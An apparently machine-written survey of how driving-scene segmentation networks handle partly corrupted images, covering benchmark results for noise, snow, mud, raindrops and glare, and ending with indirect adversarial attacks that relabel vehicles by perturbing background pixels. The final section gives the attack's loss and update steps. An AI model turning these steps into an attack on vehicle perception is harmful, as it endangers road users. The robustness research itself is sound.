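# Robustness of driving-scene segmentation when only part of the image is corrupted

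## Segmentation networks and the two kinds of corruption

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image to a class, such as road, car, person or sky. Driver-assistance systems and automated vehicles use it on camera images, generally together with other sensors such as radar, to work out where the road runs and what stands on it. Neural networks segment clear images well, but images taken on the road are sometimes damaged, often in only part of the frame. Low sun can wash out one corner, dirt can cover a strip of the windscreen, or an attacker can alter a small area on purpose. Research on localized corruption studies what the network predicts both in the damaged area and in the rest of the image.

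### From pixels to labels

A segmentation network takes in a grid of colour values and outputs one score per class for each pixel. The class with the highest score becomes the pixel's label. An image of 1024 × 2048 pixels with 19 classes yields about 40 million scores and 2.1 million labels. In *Semantic Image Segmentation*, a survey of two decades of research, Csurka, Volpi and Chidlovskii (2023) divide the classes into countable "things", such as cars and pedestrians, and "stuff", such as road, vegetation and sky, which makes up the layout of a scene. They add that the task is more than classifying each pixel separately, because neighbouring pixels are strongly related and their labels have to be consistent.

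A grey pixel may belong to a road, a wall or a van, and even a whole object can be ambiguous without its surroundings. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network*, give the example of a boat that an earlier network labelled as a car because it looked like one. The river around it should have ruled out a car, since cars are rarely on water.

Shelhamer, Long and Darrell (2016), in the journal version of *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, tested how much the surroundings contribute by blanking out parts of ordinary photographs. Their network scored 84.8 out of 100 on intact images (the measure is mean intersection over union, explained below). It scored 81.0 with the background blanked out and 19.8 with the objects blanked out, so this early network relied mostly on the object's own pixels. They then trained a second network on images with the objects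 blanked out, and it scored 37.8 on such images. A network given only the outlines of the blank areas scored 29.1, so the remaining nine points or so came from the surroundings. Context therefore holds usable information about missing pixels, but a network has to be trained to use it.

### Ways of gathering context

A convolution computes each output value from a small window of its input, typically 3 × 3 positions. The part of the image that can influence an output pixel is called that pixel's receptive field, and it grows as layers are added. Two 3 × 3 convolutions in a row cover 5 × 5 pixels, or 7 × 7 if the first moves in steps of two. Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014) turned image classifiers into fully convolutional networks (FCNs), which are built from convolutions throughout and label a whole image in one pass. Shelhamer and colleagues list three FCNs with receptive fields 355, 404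 and 907 pixels across. These sizes are theoretical, and Zhao and colleagues point out that the area with real influence is much smaller, which is why later designs added other ways to use more distant parts of the image.

Dilated convolution widens a filter's window by spacing out the positions it samples. A 3 × 3 filter with a dilation rate of 6 still samples nine positions, but they are six apart and span 13 × 13. In *Rethinking Atrous Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation*, Chen, Papandreou and colleagues (2017) used filters with rates of 6, 12 and 18 in parallel in their network, DeepLabV3. They found that as the rate nears the size of the grid the filter works on, eight of the nine positions fall outside the image and only the centre one contributes. To capture the whole scene, they also averaged over the entire grid and passed the result back to every position.

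Pyramid pooling extends this averaging to regions of several sizes. Zhao and colleagues' PSPNet averages its features over the whole image and over each cell of 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 grids, then attaches these averages to the local features at each position. Pyramid pooling raised the score from 37.2 to 41.7 on ADE20K, a varied set of scenes with 150 classes.

Transformers rely on self-attention. The network cuts the image into small squares, called tokens, and computes a query, a key and a value vector for each. It compares each token's query with the keys of the other tokens, converts the similarity scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Each token can use information from any other in a single step, and the weights depend on what the image contains.

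Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021) built *SegFormer*, a segmentation transformer based on this principle, with tokens of 4 × 4 pixels. They mapped the area that actually influences a prediction, averaging over 100 street images. In DeepLabV3+, the successor of DeepLabV3, this area stayed fairly small even at the deepest stage, while SegFormer's deepest stage drew on distant parts of the scene. SegFormer's area of influence also followed the shapes of roads, cars and buildings, while DeepLabV3+'s kept a roughly fixed pattern.

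Like transformers, the convolutional networks PSPNet and DeepLabV3 use information from the whole image to label each pixel. Each pixel receives an average over the image, so its label depends slightly on every other pixel. In pooling, the grid layout fixes which positions enter an average and with what weight, whereas self-attention computes the weights separately for each image.

### Cityscapes and the scores

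Most experiments on driving scenes use Cityscapes, which Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) presented in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*. They drove through 50 cities, mostly in Germany, with a stereo camera behind the windscreen, and had annotators outline the contents of 5,000 images by hand, which took more than an hour and a half per image. The images measure 1024 × 2048 pixels and are split into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. The test labels are secret, so robustness studies generally use the validation images. The benchmark uses 19 classes and excludes pixels that the annotators marked as unclear.

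Cordts and colleagues deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow when they collected Cityscapes, so networks trained on it learn from few examples of bad weather, and researchers have to add corruption to the images afterwards. The labels are also imperfect. Two people who annotated the same 30 images agreed on 96% of the pixels.

Three scores are common, and they can give very different impressions of the same prediction. Take an image of 100 pixels with three classes:

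| True class | Pixels | Labelled road | Labelled car | Labelled person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 80 | 78 | 2 | 0 |
| Car | 15 | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Person | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels with the right label, which here is (78 + 12 + 2) / 100, or 92%. Mean class accuracy is the average of that share within each true class. The shares for road, car and person are 97.5%, 80% and 40%, so the mean is 72.5%. Mean intersection over union, or mIoU, also lowers a class's score when other pixels are wrongly given its label. The score for each class is the number of correctly labelled pixels divided by the number that belong to the class, carry its label, or both. The scores are 78/86, 12/17 and 2/5, and their average is 67.1%.

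Missing most of the person barely lowers the network's pixel accuracy, because people fill so little of the picture. The gap between the measures is just as clear in practice, where one of Shelhamer and colleagues' networks had a pixel accuracy of 90.5% but a mean class accuracy of 76.5% and an mIoU of 63.6%.

### The networks that recur

Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2025) ran the central experiment on localized corruption, reported in *Benchmarking the Spatial Robustness of DNNs via Natural and Adversarial Localized Corruptions*. They tested 14 networks from seven families, all fast enough for many real-time uses. Three of the families are PSPNet, DeepLabV3 and SegFormer, and the other four are convolutional networks.

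ICNet is an early real-time design that Xie and colleagues list at 30 images per second and 67.7% mIoU on Cityscapes. The benchmark includes three versions of BiSeNet with very different accuracy. DDRNet, from *Deep Dual-resolution Networks for Real-time and Accurate Semantic Segmentation of Road Scenes* (2021), runs two deep branches that exchange information and adds its own pyramid pooling module. Its slim version processes 102 images per second at 77.4% mIoU. *PIDNet* (2022) describes a three-branch network whose small version reaches 78.6% at 93 images per second and whose large version reaches 80.6%.

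| Family | Type | Versions in the benchmark | Score on clean images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiSeNet | convolutional | X39, R18, R101 | 70.6, 78.0, 82.3 |
| ICNet | convolutional | one | 72.7 |
| DeepLabV3 | convolutional | MobileNet, ResNet | 76.7, 80.6 |
| PSPNet | convolutional | one | 81.6 |
| DDRNet | convolutional | 23-slim, 23 | 80.8, 83.2 |
| PIDNet | convolutional | S, M, L | 80.0, 80.6, 82.1 |
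| SegFormer | transformer | B0, B1 | 79.3, 80.9 |

The benchmark labels the scores in the table "MAcc", which usually means mean class accuracy. But Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues print a formula that weights all pixels equally, as pixel accuracy does.

Only two of the 14 networks are transformers, and they are the two smallest of SegFormer's six sizes, so the benchmark gives limited evidence about transformers. Their scores on clean images are in the middle of the group, so an advantage on clean images cannot explain any difference between them and the other networks under corruption.

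### Natural corruption and adversarial perturbation

Natural corruption is damage that nobody aimed at the network. Weather and poor light cause it, as do camera movement, sensor noise and flaws in the lens. Researchers mostly simulate it with ImageNet-C, a set of image transformations that Hendrycks and Dietterich devised for testing image classifiers. Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, applied it to whole Cityscapes images. The types fall into four groups:

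- blur (motion, defocus, frosted glass, Gaussian)
- noise (Gaussian, impulse, shot, speckle)
- weather (snow, spatter, fog, frost)
- digital changes (brightness, contrast, saturation, JPEG compression)

Each type comes in five severities, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong).

Some types of corruption do far more damage than others. With its best backbone (the part of the network that extracts features), DeepLabV3+ had an mIoU of 78.6% on clean images and 68.0% under brightness changes, but 18.8% under snow, each averaged over the five severities. Kamann and Rother also thought the simulations weren't realistic enough and added some of their own. Under their model of camera noise, which is stronger in dark areas, the same network scored 50.2%, against 14.9% under plain Gaussian noise. Some of that gap may reflect how strong each setting is. Even so, an ImageNet-C score measures performance under a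 particular simulation and is a weak guide to how a network will perform on a given camera's images in real snow.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to pixel values computed to make the network err. The usual method calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error on the image, then moves every value a small step in the direction that increases the error. It repeats this many times, 50 in the main tests of Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues.

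A bound, ε, keeps the change to each colour value small. Images commonly store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so ε = 16/255 means that no value may move by more than 16 steps. A value of 120, for example, can end anywhere between 104 and 136. The benchmark uses 16/255 and 32/255. The bound does not limit how many pixels change. In a localized attack, the chosen region sets that limit. Adversarial patches, which are visible patterns that an attacker can print and place in the scene, have no such tight bound.

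Simulated snow or noise tests how well a network performs under typical damage, while an attack searches for the worst change it can find within the bound. Such changes may be very unlikely to arise by chance, so a network can do well on one test and badly on the other.

### What changes when only part of the image is corrupted

When corruption covers the whole image, a single score describes the outcome. For partial corruption, Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues also set out to learn whether errors spread from the corrupted area to untouched pixels, and whether the clean part of the image helps the network label the corrupted part. Accuracy outside the corrupted area bears on the first question, and accuracy inside it bears on the second.

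Context can let damaged pixels change the labels of clean ones, and can let clean pixels help the network label damaged ones. In a network made only of stacked convolutions, pixels outside a given pixel's receptive field cannot affect its label, whether they are damaged or clean. Pooling over the whole image and self-attention remove this limit. If glare hides the lower half of a van, for example, a network that uses the visible roof may still label the entire van correctly, but the same connection may let the glare change the label of the roof or of the road beside the van.

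## Natural corruption of part of the image

Corrupting half of an image makes segmentation networks mislabel pixels in the other half too. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues found this in all 14 networks they tested, although the size of the effect varied a lot between networks and types of corruption. They simulated the corruption in square blocks, whereas mud, water and glare leave softer and messier marks. Researchers have tested these physical causes as well, but they usually report one score for the whole image, which shows less about where the errors occur.

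### How the benchmark corrupts an image

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues shrank the 500 Cityscapes validation images to save computation. They divided each image into blocks of 256 × 256 pixels, selected each block independently with a probability of one half, and applied a transformation from ImageNet-C only to the selected blocks. The corrupted share therefore varies from image to image and averages one half.

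New blocks were drawn for every image, and the results were averaged over five runs, using the same random seeds for all networks. With random placement over so many draws, the corrupted and untouched blocks contain much the same mix of road, cars and sky, so a network's usual score on clean images is a reasonable baseline for both.

Inside accuracy is measured only on the corrupted pixels, and outside accuracy only on the rest. The outside pixels are the same as in the clean image, so any drop in outside accuracy must come from the corrupted blocks.

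The software can apply every ImageNet-C corruption, and the main results cover Gaussian noise, snow and brightness at severities 1, 3 and 5. These are the scores at severity 5 for some of the networks, with averages for the 12 convolutional ones:

| Network | Clean | Noise, inside | Noise, outside | Snow, inside | Snow, outside | Brightness, inside | Brightness, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
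| SegFormer-B1 | 80.9 | 42.2 | 77.7 | 21.1 | 74.5 | 66.0 | 78.6 |
| SegFormer-B0 | 79.3 | 34.8 | 73.0 | 19.6 | 69.9 | 62.0 | 75.7 |
| BiSeNet-R101 | 82.3 | 22.4 | 70.7 | 19.8 | 68.2 | 53.7 | 74.1 |
| DeepLabV3-ResNet | 80.6 | 16.3 | 58.1 | 22.3 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 73.0 |
| DeepLabV3-MobileNet | 76.7 | 20.2 | 57.6 | 25.2 | 59.9 | 59.2 | 69.4 |
| PIDNet-M | 80.6 | 10.1 | 64.4 | 22.6 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 71.2 |
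| PIDNet-S | 80.0 | 12.2 | 52.8 | 18.2 | 61.2 | 48.8 | 69.0 |
| Average of 12 convolutional networks | 79.1 | 16.3 | 58.2 | 19.8 | 61.4 | 49.8 | 68.6 |

### Noise, snow and brightness

Noise produced the widest gap between the networks. SegFormer-B1 scored 42.2 inside the noisy blocks, almost twice as much as the best convolutional network, BiSeNet-R101. Outside the blocks, where the pixels were unchanged, SegFormer-B1 lost only 3.2 points compared with clean images, while BiSeNet-R101 lost 11.6 and PIDNet-S lost 27.2, a third of its clean score.

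SegFormer-B1's lead over the convolutional networks grows as the noise gets stronger. At severity 1, it scored 72.5 inside the corrupted region, close to PIDNet-L's 69.0. At severity 3, it still scored 60.2, while no convolutional network exceeded 42.4. Testing only mild noise would have made it seem that the choice of network hardly matters.

Results also vary widely within one family. The three versions of BiSeNet, which have different backbones, lost 27.2, 15.6 and 11.6 points outside the noise at severity 5. Whether a model is convolutional is therefore only a rough guide to how far its errors will spread.

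Snow gave a different result. At severity 5, every network did badly inside the snowy blocks, with scores from 11.6 to 25.2. DeepLabV3-MobileNet scored highest there, and SegFormer-B1 came fourth. But SegFormer-B1's errors spread less beyond the blocks, where it scored 74.5, well ahead of the best convolutional network at 68.2.

PIDNet-M and PIDNet-S show the same pattern under noise. PIDNet-M scored lower than PIDNet-S inside the noisy blocks but almost 12 points higher outside them. Classifying damaged pixels and staying accurate on clean ones seem to be partly separate abilities, and a single score for the whole image would not distinguish them.

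The simulated snow is also harsh at its mildest setting. No network scored above 50.5 inside the corrupted part of the image under severity 1 snow, while 13 of the 14 did under severity 1 noise. Each type of corruption has its own severity scale, so severity 3 snow and severity 3 noise aren't equally bad.

Brightness did the least harm. Inside the brightened blocks, DeepLabV3-ResNet almost matched SegFormer-B1 at severity 5 and scored slightly higher at severity 3 (71.7 against 70.2), though DeepLabV3-ResNet had one of the larger losses under noise. Outside the brightened blocks, SegFormer-B1 again lost the least, 2.3 points, compared with an average of 10.5 for the convolutional networks.

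Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks remain valid alternatives to SegFormer inside snowy and brightened areas, and that SegFormer has the advantage under noise and in the untouched pixels. The scores support this conclusion, but for brightness the support comes mostly from the two DeepLabV3 networks, since the other ten scored at least eight points below SegFormer-B0 at severity 5.

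### Larger corrupted areas

The researchers kept severity at 3 and varied the corruption ratio r, the share of the image they corrupted, to see how damage grows with the corrupted area. They plotted relative corruption error (RCE), the share of a region's clean accuracy that the network loses. For example, a network whose accuracy in a region falls from 80 to 60 has an RCE of 0.25 there.

When snow covered only a small area, both DeepLabV3 networks did about as well as SegFormer, inside and outside the corrupted area. As r increased, their RCE rose faster than SegFormer's. Under noise, SegFormer was clearly ahead even when r was small. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues believe that global attention explains most of this advantage, because it lets the network draw on clean areas, but the experiment did not separate the effect of attention from that of the rest of the design.

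Some of the growth in error outside the corrupted area follows from geometry. A block that isn't on the image border has eight neighbours. When r is 0.1, the chance that all eight are clean is 43%; when r is 0.5, it is 1 in 256. At the higher ratio almost every untouched block touches a corrupted one, so even a network whose errors travel only a short way will lose accuracy in many clean blocks. The outside scores show that errors cross the boundary but not how far they travel, because the scores pool pixels right beside a corrupted block with pixels in the middle of a clean one.

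### Architecture or training

At severity 5, SegFormer-B0 and B1 both consistently lead outside the corrupted blocks. But they are the benchmark's only transformers, and they share a design and may share much of their training.

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues used 14 networks that others had already trained. They did not retrain them with the same data, image alterations and schedule, so a difference in scores may come from the architecture, the training or both. The researchers note that all the networks had conventional training, in which any artificial change applies to the whole image. None was trained on partly corrupted images, and the researchers leave such training to future work.

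Corrupting part of the image reduced accuracy in the rest of it for all 14 networks, under every corruption and severity in the results. The loss ranged from less than a point, as for SegFormer-B1 under mild noise, to more than 25 points. This is the firmest result, since it doesn't depend on a fair comparison between network families.

### Mud and dirt on the lens

Many cars have four wide-angle cameras on the outside for parking and slow driving. Tyres splash them with mud and water, and wind blows dust onto them. In *Let's Get Dirty*, Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues (2019) measured how this affects segmentation.

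They first recorded real dirt by spreading a substance on the lens and driving around. That gave them no clean copy of the same view, so they could not tell how much accuracy the dirt had cost. They therefore generated dirt on clean images. A CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate between two collections of images without matched pairs, turned a clean picture into a dirty one. It also altered parts of the picture that were meant to stay clean, so a second network located the dirt in the result and produced a mask. The researchers smoothed the edges of this mask and used it to blend the two pictures:

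final image = (1 − m) × clean image + m × dirty image

The mask value m ranges from 0 to 1. Where m is 0.3, the pixel's colour is a blend of 70% clean image and 30% dirt.

The team made 10,000 clean and dirty pairs from WoodScape, a driving dataset from wide-angle cameras, and set aside a fifth for testing. They trained one DeepLabV3+ on clean images and another on dirty ones, then repeated the experiment on Cityscapes. The scores are mIoU in per cent:

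| Dataset | Trained on | Clean test images | Dirty test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoodScape | clean | 56.6 | 34.8 |
| WoodScape | dirty | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| Cityscapes | clean | 38.1 | 26.6 |
| Cityscapes | dirty | 35.5 | 38.0 |

Dirt lowered the clean-trained network's score on WoodScape by 21.8 points. Training on dirty images recovered 13.4 of those points but lowered the score on clean images by 4.5. On Cityscapes, the same training recovered nearly the whole loss, but the networks there were weak even on clean images. The best DeepLabV3+ that Kamann and Rother tested on Cityscapes scored 78.6% on clean images, about twice as high as those networks, and a strong network may respond differently.

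The recovery is probably also optimistic because the same generator produced the dirt in the training and test images. Uřičář and colleagues also trained networks to find dirt in real images. A network trained only on generated dirt scored 47.4%, one trained only on real dirt scored 74.0%, and one trained on both scored 91.7%. Adding generated dirt to real examples helped a lot, but generated dirt was a poor replacement for them, even though people without expert knowledge could not tell the two apart.

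Those detection figures also need some caution. Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, found imprecise annotations in the WoodScape dirt data and leakage between its splits, which lets a network score well on images too similar to those it trained on. It is unclear whether this affected the 2019 results.

### Water drops

A water drop bends light like a small extra lens. The pixels inside it show a blurred and shifted view of the scene, so a drop over the road may contain a piece of sky. Porav, Bruls and Newman (2019), in *I Can See Clearly Now*, simulate this by looking up each pixel's colour somewhere else in the image. The pixel at position (u, v) inside a drop shows the scene point at

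(u + R × B, v + G × B)

where R and G describe how the drop bends light horizontally and vertically, and B is its thickness. With noise, a pixel still holds a distorted version of its own colour. Inside a drop it can hold the perfectly good colour of another object.

The team also photographed real drops. To get a clean copy of each image, they mounted two cameras 29 mm apart behind a chamber with clear panels. A nozzle sprayed one half of the chamber with drops 1 to 8 mm wide, while the other half stayed dry. They collected about 50,000 pairs of images while driving around Oxford and selected 4,818 pairs for training and testing. They labelled the road markings in 500 of the test images.

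They compared two remedies. One was to retrain the segmentation network with rainy images added. The other was to leave that network alone and clean each picture first with a separate network that had learned to remove drops. The scores are intersection over union, in per cent, for road markings in the first three rows and averaged over the Cityscapes classes in the last:

| Test | Clear | With drops | Retrained network | Drops removed first |
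|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford road markings, real drops | 59.4 | 39.6 | 43.4 | 54.4 |
| Oxford road markings, simulated drops | 59.4 | 28.7 | 54.1 | 56.9 |
| CamVid road markings, simulated drops | 55.1 | 27.9 | 40.5 | 44.4 |
| Cityscapes, simulated drops | 69.2 | 40.5 | 61.1 | 65.1 |

Removing the drops worked better than retraining in every test. In Oxford, retraining recovered 83% of the loss from simulated drops but only 19% of the loss from real ones. If the team had tested only simulated drops, retraining would have looked like a nearly complete solution.

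With real drops, the original network's recall, the share of true marking pixels it found, fell from 91.8% to 62.8%. Retraining raised recall to 80.7% but also produced more false detections, so precision, the share of detections that were correct, slipped from 51.2% to 48.6%.

Segmenting road markings is a narrow task with only two classes, and the real-drop results don't cover cars or people. The drop-removal network also processed images far more slowly than a driving camera delivers them. On the hardware of the time, it handled about one image per second at 1280 × 960 pixels, or three at 640 × 480.

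### Sun glare and lens flare

Alam, Kaleem and Kelouwani (2024), in *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles*, list the sun, oncoming headlights and reflections from snow or ice as common sources of glare. They tested ways of reducing glare on object detection, recognition and tracking, depth estimation and lane detection, but not on segmentation, which has generally had less attention in work on glare. *A Survey of Semantic Segmentation* (2016) listed lens flare as a case worth testing and noted the lack of systematic work on it.

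*Flare7K++* (2023), a dataset for removing flare at night, separates the light source, the glow around it, the streaks and the reflective flare, which is a ghost image caused by reflections inside the lens. The glow surrounds the lamp, but the ghost can appear on the far side of the picture, so one bright light can damage two separate regions. *Nighttime Smartphone Reflective Flare Removal Using Optical Center Symmetry Prior* (2023) uses the fact that rotating the ghost by 180 degrees around the optical centre lines it up with the lamp that caused it.

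In an example from the same work, a segmentation network for night scenes labels a reflective flare as a pole. The flare doesn't hide anything important, but it is shaped like an object, and noise rarely produces such a convincing shape. One example doesn't show how often this error occurs, but the benchmark's noise and brightness tests are unlikely to reveal it.

Glare can also cause errors in systems that look for dirt. *TiledSoilingNet* (Das, Křížek and colleagues, 2020) trained a network to find soiled parts of a lens, and the network often mistook overexposed areas for opaque dirt. It also made errors on clouds in a wide sky. These errors matter if the car responds by washing the lens, because washing doesn't remove glare.

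### Raindrops and flares in the BRAVO challenge

The test images in the 2024 BRAVO challenge included 500 Cityscapes validation images with simulated raindrops on the lens and 308 with simulated flares (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024, *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*). In the main track, teams could train only on ordinary Cityscapes images, so their networks were not trained on either kind of damage.

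BRAVO judges confidence as well as accuracy. Its "semantic" score combines mIoU with five measures of whether the network is confident when right and doubtful when wrong. The combination is a harmonic mean, which a single low value pulls down sharply. Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024), in *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*, list these scores for many networks. The mIoU in the last column averages five sets of test images, including bad weather and unusual objects as well as drops and flares:

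| Network | Flare, combined score | Raindrops, combined score | mIoU over five test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 72.4 | 73.8 | 75.9 |
| DINOv2, small | 70.6 | 72.9 | 66.5 |
| DeiT III, small | 71.4 | 65.6 | 44.9 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 67.4 |
| ObsNet with DeepLabV3+ | 50.9 | 52.0 | 65.3 |
| Mask2Former with Swin-B | 41.1 | 26.7 | 67.2 |

DINOv2 and DeiT III are transformers pre-trained on general images and then adapted to street scenes. Mask2Former with Swin-B has by far the lowest raindrop score in the table, but its mIoU over the five sets is within 0.2 points of SegFormer-B5's. DeiT III shows the opposite pattern. The combined scores mostly reflect how well a network's confidence indicates when it is wrong, so they are not a measure of accuracy under raindrops.

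SegFormer-B5 and the DeepLabV3+ network perform almost equally under both kinds of damage, so these results don't show the SegFormer advantage found in the 14-model benchmark. They don't contradict the benchmark either, because B5 is much larger than B0 and B1, the damage is different, and poor confidence estimates could hide an advantage in accuracy.

The two small transformers are more useful for judging the benchmark. Both use tokens of 16 × 16 pixels and the same simple output layer, and Kerssies and colleagues fine-tuned both on Cityscapes. They differ mainly in pre-training, since DINOv2 used a vast and varied image collection and DeiT III used the standard ImageNet set. Their mIoU differs by 21.6 points. Some of that gap may already exist on clean images, and the five test sets cover much more than local damage. Still, if pre-training can matter this much with nearly the same architecture,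 it could also explain part of the difference between SegFormer and the convolutional networks.

### How real damage differs from square blocks

The benchmark treats every pixel as either corrupted or clean, and its blocks have straight, sharp edges. Dirt on a lens is too close to be in focus, so its edges fade into the picture. Sharp edges could make the test harder than real dirt would, because they add lines that don't belong to the scene, or easier, because they mark exactly where the damage starts. The published results don't show which effect is stronger.

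Much real damage is also translucent. Uřičář and colleagues show a view through a water drop in which a detector still finds a bus, but the road labels in the same area are badly wrong. Das and colleagues sort lens dirt into transparent, semi-transparent and opaque, but their annotators did not always apply these classes consistently. Their trained network recognised 89% of mostly opaque tiles (rectangular sections of the image) but only 58% of mostly transparent ones. Accuracy inside and outside real dirt therefore depends on someone's judgement of where the dirt ends.

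A raindrop may even affect pixels beyond its edge. *Raindrop Clarity* (2024), a collection of real raindrop photographs taken by day and night, includes pictures in which the camera focused on the drops, blurring the whole background even though the drops cover only part of the image. Simulations tend to miss the difference in focus between real drops and the scene behind them, so *Unsupervised Network for Single Image Raindrop Removal* (2024) leaves out the simulated half of a raindrop dataset.

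Gaussian noise adds a separate random error to each pixel, so averaging neighbouring pixels recovers some of the original image. Blur has already averaged neighbouring pixels, so many different sharp scenes produce the same blurred image, and a thin pole or distant pedestrian can disappear completely. Opaque mud and fully overexposed glare leave nothing of the scene to recover in the areas they cover. Robustness to noise may therefore help a network little under mud, where it can only guess from the surroundings.

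The benchmark draws new blocks for every image, but mud dries and stays in the same place on the lens, and drops move slowly. If errors changed at random between video frames, a system could reduce them by combining frames. Dried mud can cause the same error at the same spot in frame after frame. However, a mark that stays put while the scene moves is easier to recognise as dirt, and the car can wash it off. Neither the benchmark nor the two 2019 studies measured segmentation errors over a sequence of frames.

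Newer test sets reproduce some of these features. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds simulated dirt, water blur, scratches and dirt patterns from WoodScape to driving images. Its dirt comes in three severities and is stronger in bright parts of the image, where real dirt is more noticeable. *Learning from synthetic photorealistic raindrop for single image raindrop removal* (2026) provides about 30,000 images with physically modelled drops on Cityscapes backgrounds, each with a map of where the drops are. Such maps would let researchers calculate accuracy inside and outside the drops, as the benchmark does for noise.

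Other recent tests are simpler or cover the whole scene. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) blanks out a randomly placed rectangle in Cityscapes images to imitate an object blocking the view. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) simulates falling rain and wet roads, whose effects are not limited to one spot on the lens.

### Pixels hidden behind dirt

If opaque mud covers part of the road, the image contains no direct evidence of what the mud hides. Researchers then have to decide what counts as a correct answer, and their choices differ between studies.

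Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues score the prediction for every corrupted pixel against its label in the clean image. This suits their interest in how far clean surroundings help, and their corruptions usually leave some of the scene visible. Under opaque mud, however, the network would also get credit for guessing. Road usually continues behind a small splash, so guessing "road" will often be right. But if the splash hid a child, the image would be the same and the network would still answer "road".

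When scoring a network, Vu and colleagues leave out pixels hidden by the brightest part of a flare, so the score covers only what the network could reasonably identify. But this also means the network loses no accuracy if it confidently labels a hidden area as empty road, which could be dangerous in a car.

Another option is for the network to indicate where its view is blocked. Das and colleagues want a driving system to keep working in the clean areas while lowering its confidence in the dirty ones. Uřičář and colleagues describe an extra "unknown" class in their dirty data, but they also describe using the true labels behind the dirt so that the network learns to fill in the hidden parts of the scene. They found the filled-in labels less reliable than those on clean images and prone to overfitting. The two approaches require conflicting outputs at the same pixel, so it is hard to know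 exactly what their recovered 13.4 points represent.

For driving, it makes sense to score regions separately according to how badly they are damaged. Untouched pixels should count in full, even when there is dirt elsewhere in the image. Where the damage is translucent, it is still fair to score predictions against the true label. Behind opaque dirt, low confidence is more useful than a guess that happens to be right, and any test of how well a model infers what is hidden should have its own score.

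Separate scores would also make the older results easier to interpret. Suppose mud covers 30% of an image and a network gets every pixel under it wrong. Its pixel accuracy could fall by about 30% even if no errors spread beyond the mud. A network that did well under the mud but made new errors elsewhere could have the same overall accuracy. The 2019 studies of dirt and raindrops each give a single score for the whole image, so they show that dirt and raindrops on the lens lower the score, but not how much of the drop comes from pixels the camera could still see clearly.

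## Small perturbed regions and printed patches that change distant pixels

An attacker can make a segmentation network relabel cars as road or buildings without changing any pixels on the cars. In digital images, small computed changes to the background work reliably against networks that gather context from the whole scene. Adversarial patches on simulated billboards and a printed poster have done less harm, and most of it was close to the patch.

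### Searching for a harmful change

The attacker chooses a corruption mask M, the pixels that may be altered, and a fooling region F, the pixels whose labels the attacker wants to change. An attack is direct if M and F overlap, as when someone alters a car to hide it, and indirect if they don't, as when someone alters the road beside the car instead. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) introduced indirect attacks for segmentation.

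The search needs a number that measures how far the network's output is from the one the attacker wants. The usual choice is cross-entropy, J, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a label. If the network gives "road" a probability of 0.9 at some pixel, J for "road" is 0.11 there. If the probability is 0.1, J is 2.30. To turn vehicles into background, Nakka and Salzmann look for the perturbation δ that minimises

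(sum over pixels in F of J for the target label) + (sum over all other pixels of J for the original label)

The network calculates its probabilities from the image X + M × δ, so the change is zero wherever M is zero. Minimising the first sum moves the predictions for pixels in F towards their new labels, and minimising the second helps keep the other pixels' labels unchanged. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, so its first sum uses −J for the original label.

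The search for δ uses the same repeated small steps as other adversarial perturbations, a method called projected gradient descent. Each step moves every value inside the mask by a fixed amount α against the gradient, which is the direction in which the total rises:

δ ← clip(δ − α × sign(gradient))

The clipping, called "projection", limits the change in each pixel value to at most the perturbation bound ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, with step size α = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, a value reaches the bound after 100 steps in the same direction. Some attacks instead limit the overall size of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of all squared changes), which allows a few large changes among many small ones.

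### Relabelling traffic from the background

Nakka and Salzmann attacked five networks on Cityscapes images of 512 × 1024 pixels. FCN is a plain convolutional network. DRNet adds dilated convolutions, PSPNet adds pyramid pooling, and DANet adds self-attention. PSANet connects each position to all others through learned weights.

They chose 150 validation images in which vehicles fill at least 8% of the picture. The attacker could change any pixel of a static class, such as road, building or sky. The fooling region was everything that can move, people included, and the target for each of its pixels was the label of the nearest background. Each attack ran for up to 100 steps and stopped early once 90% of these pixels had their target labels, so a result of 90% means complete success by that standard. Since ε was 100 times α, the step size determined the strength of the attack. The last three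 columns give the percentage of pixels in the fooling region that took the target label:

| Network | Clean mIoU (%) | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 66 | 5 | 29 | 55 |
| DRNet | 64 | 6 | 56 | 84 |
| DANet | 67 | 5 | 79 | 90 |
| PSANet | 72 | 14 | 85 | 90 |
| PSPNet | 73 | 12 | 85 | 89 |

An ε of 0.01 is less than 3 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, far below the 16 steps in the 14-model benchmark. Yet this perturbation relabeled 85% of the traffic in the outputs of PSPNet and PSANet, compared with 29% for FCN. About 98% of the labels outside the fooling region stayed the same, so the segmentation still showed a plausible street, but with most of its traffic missing.

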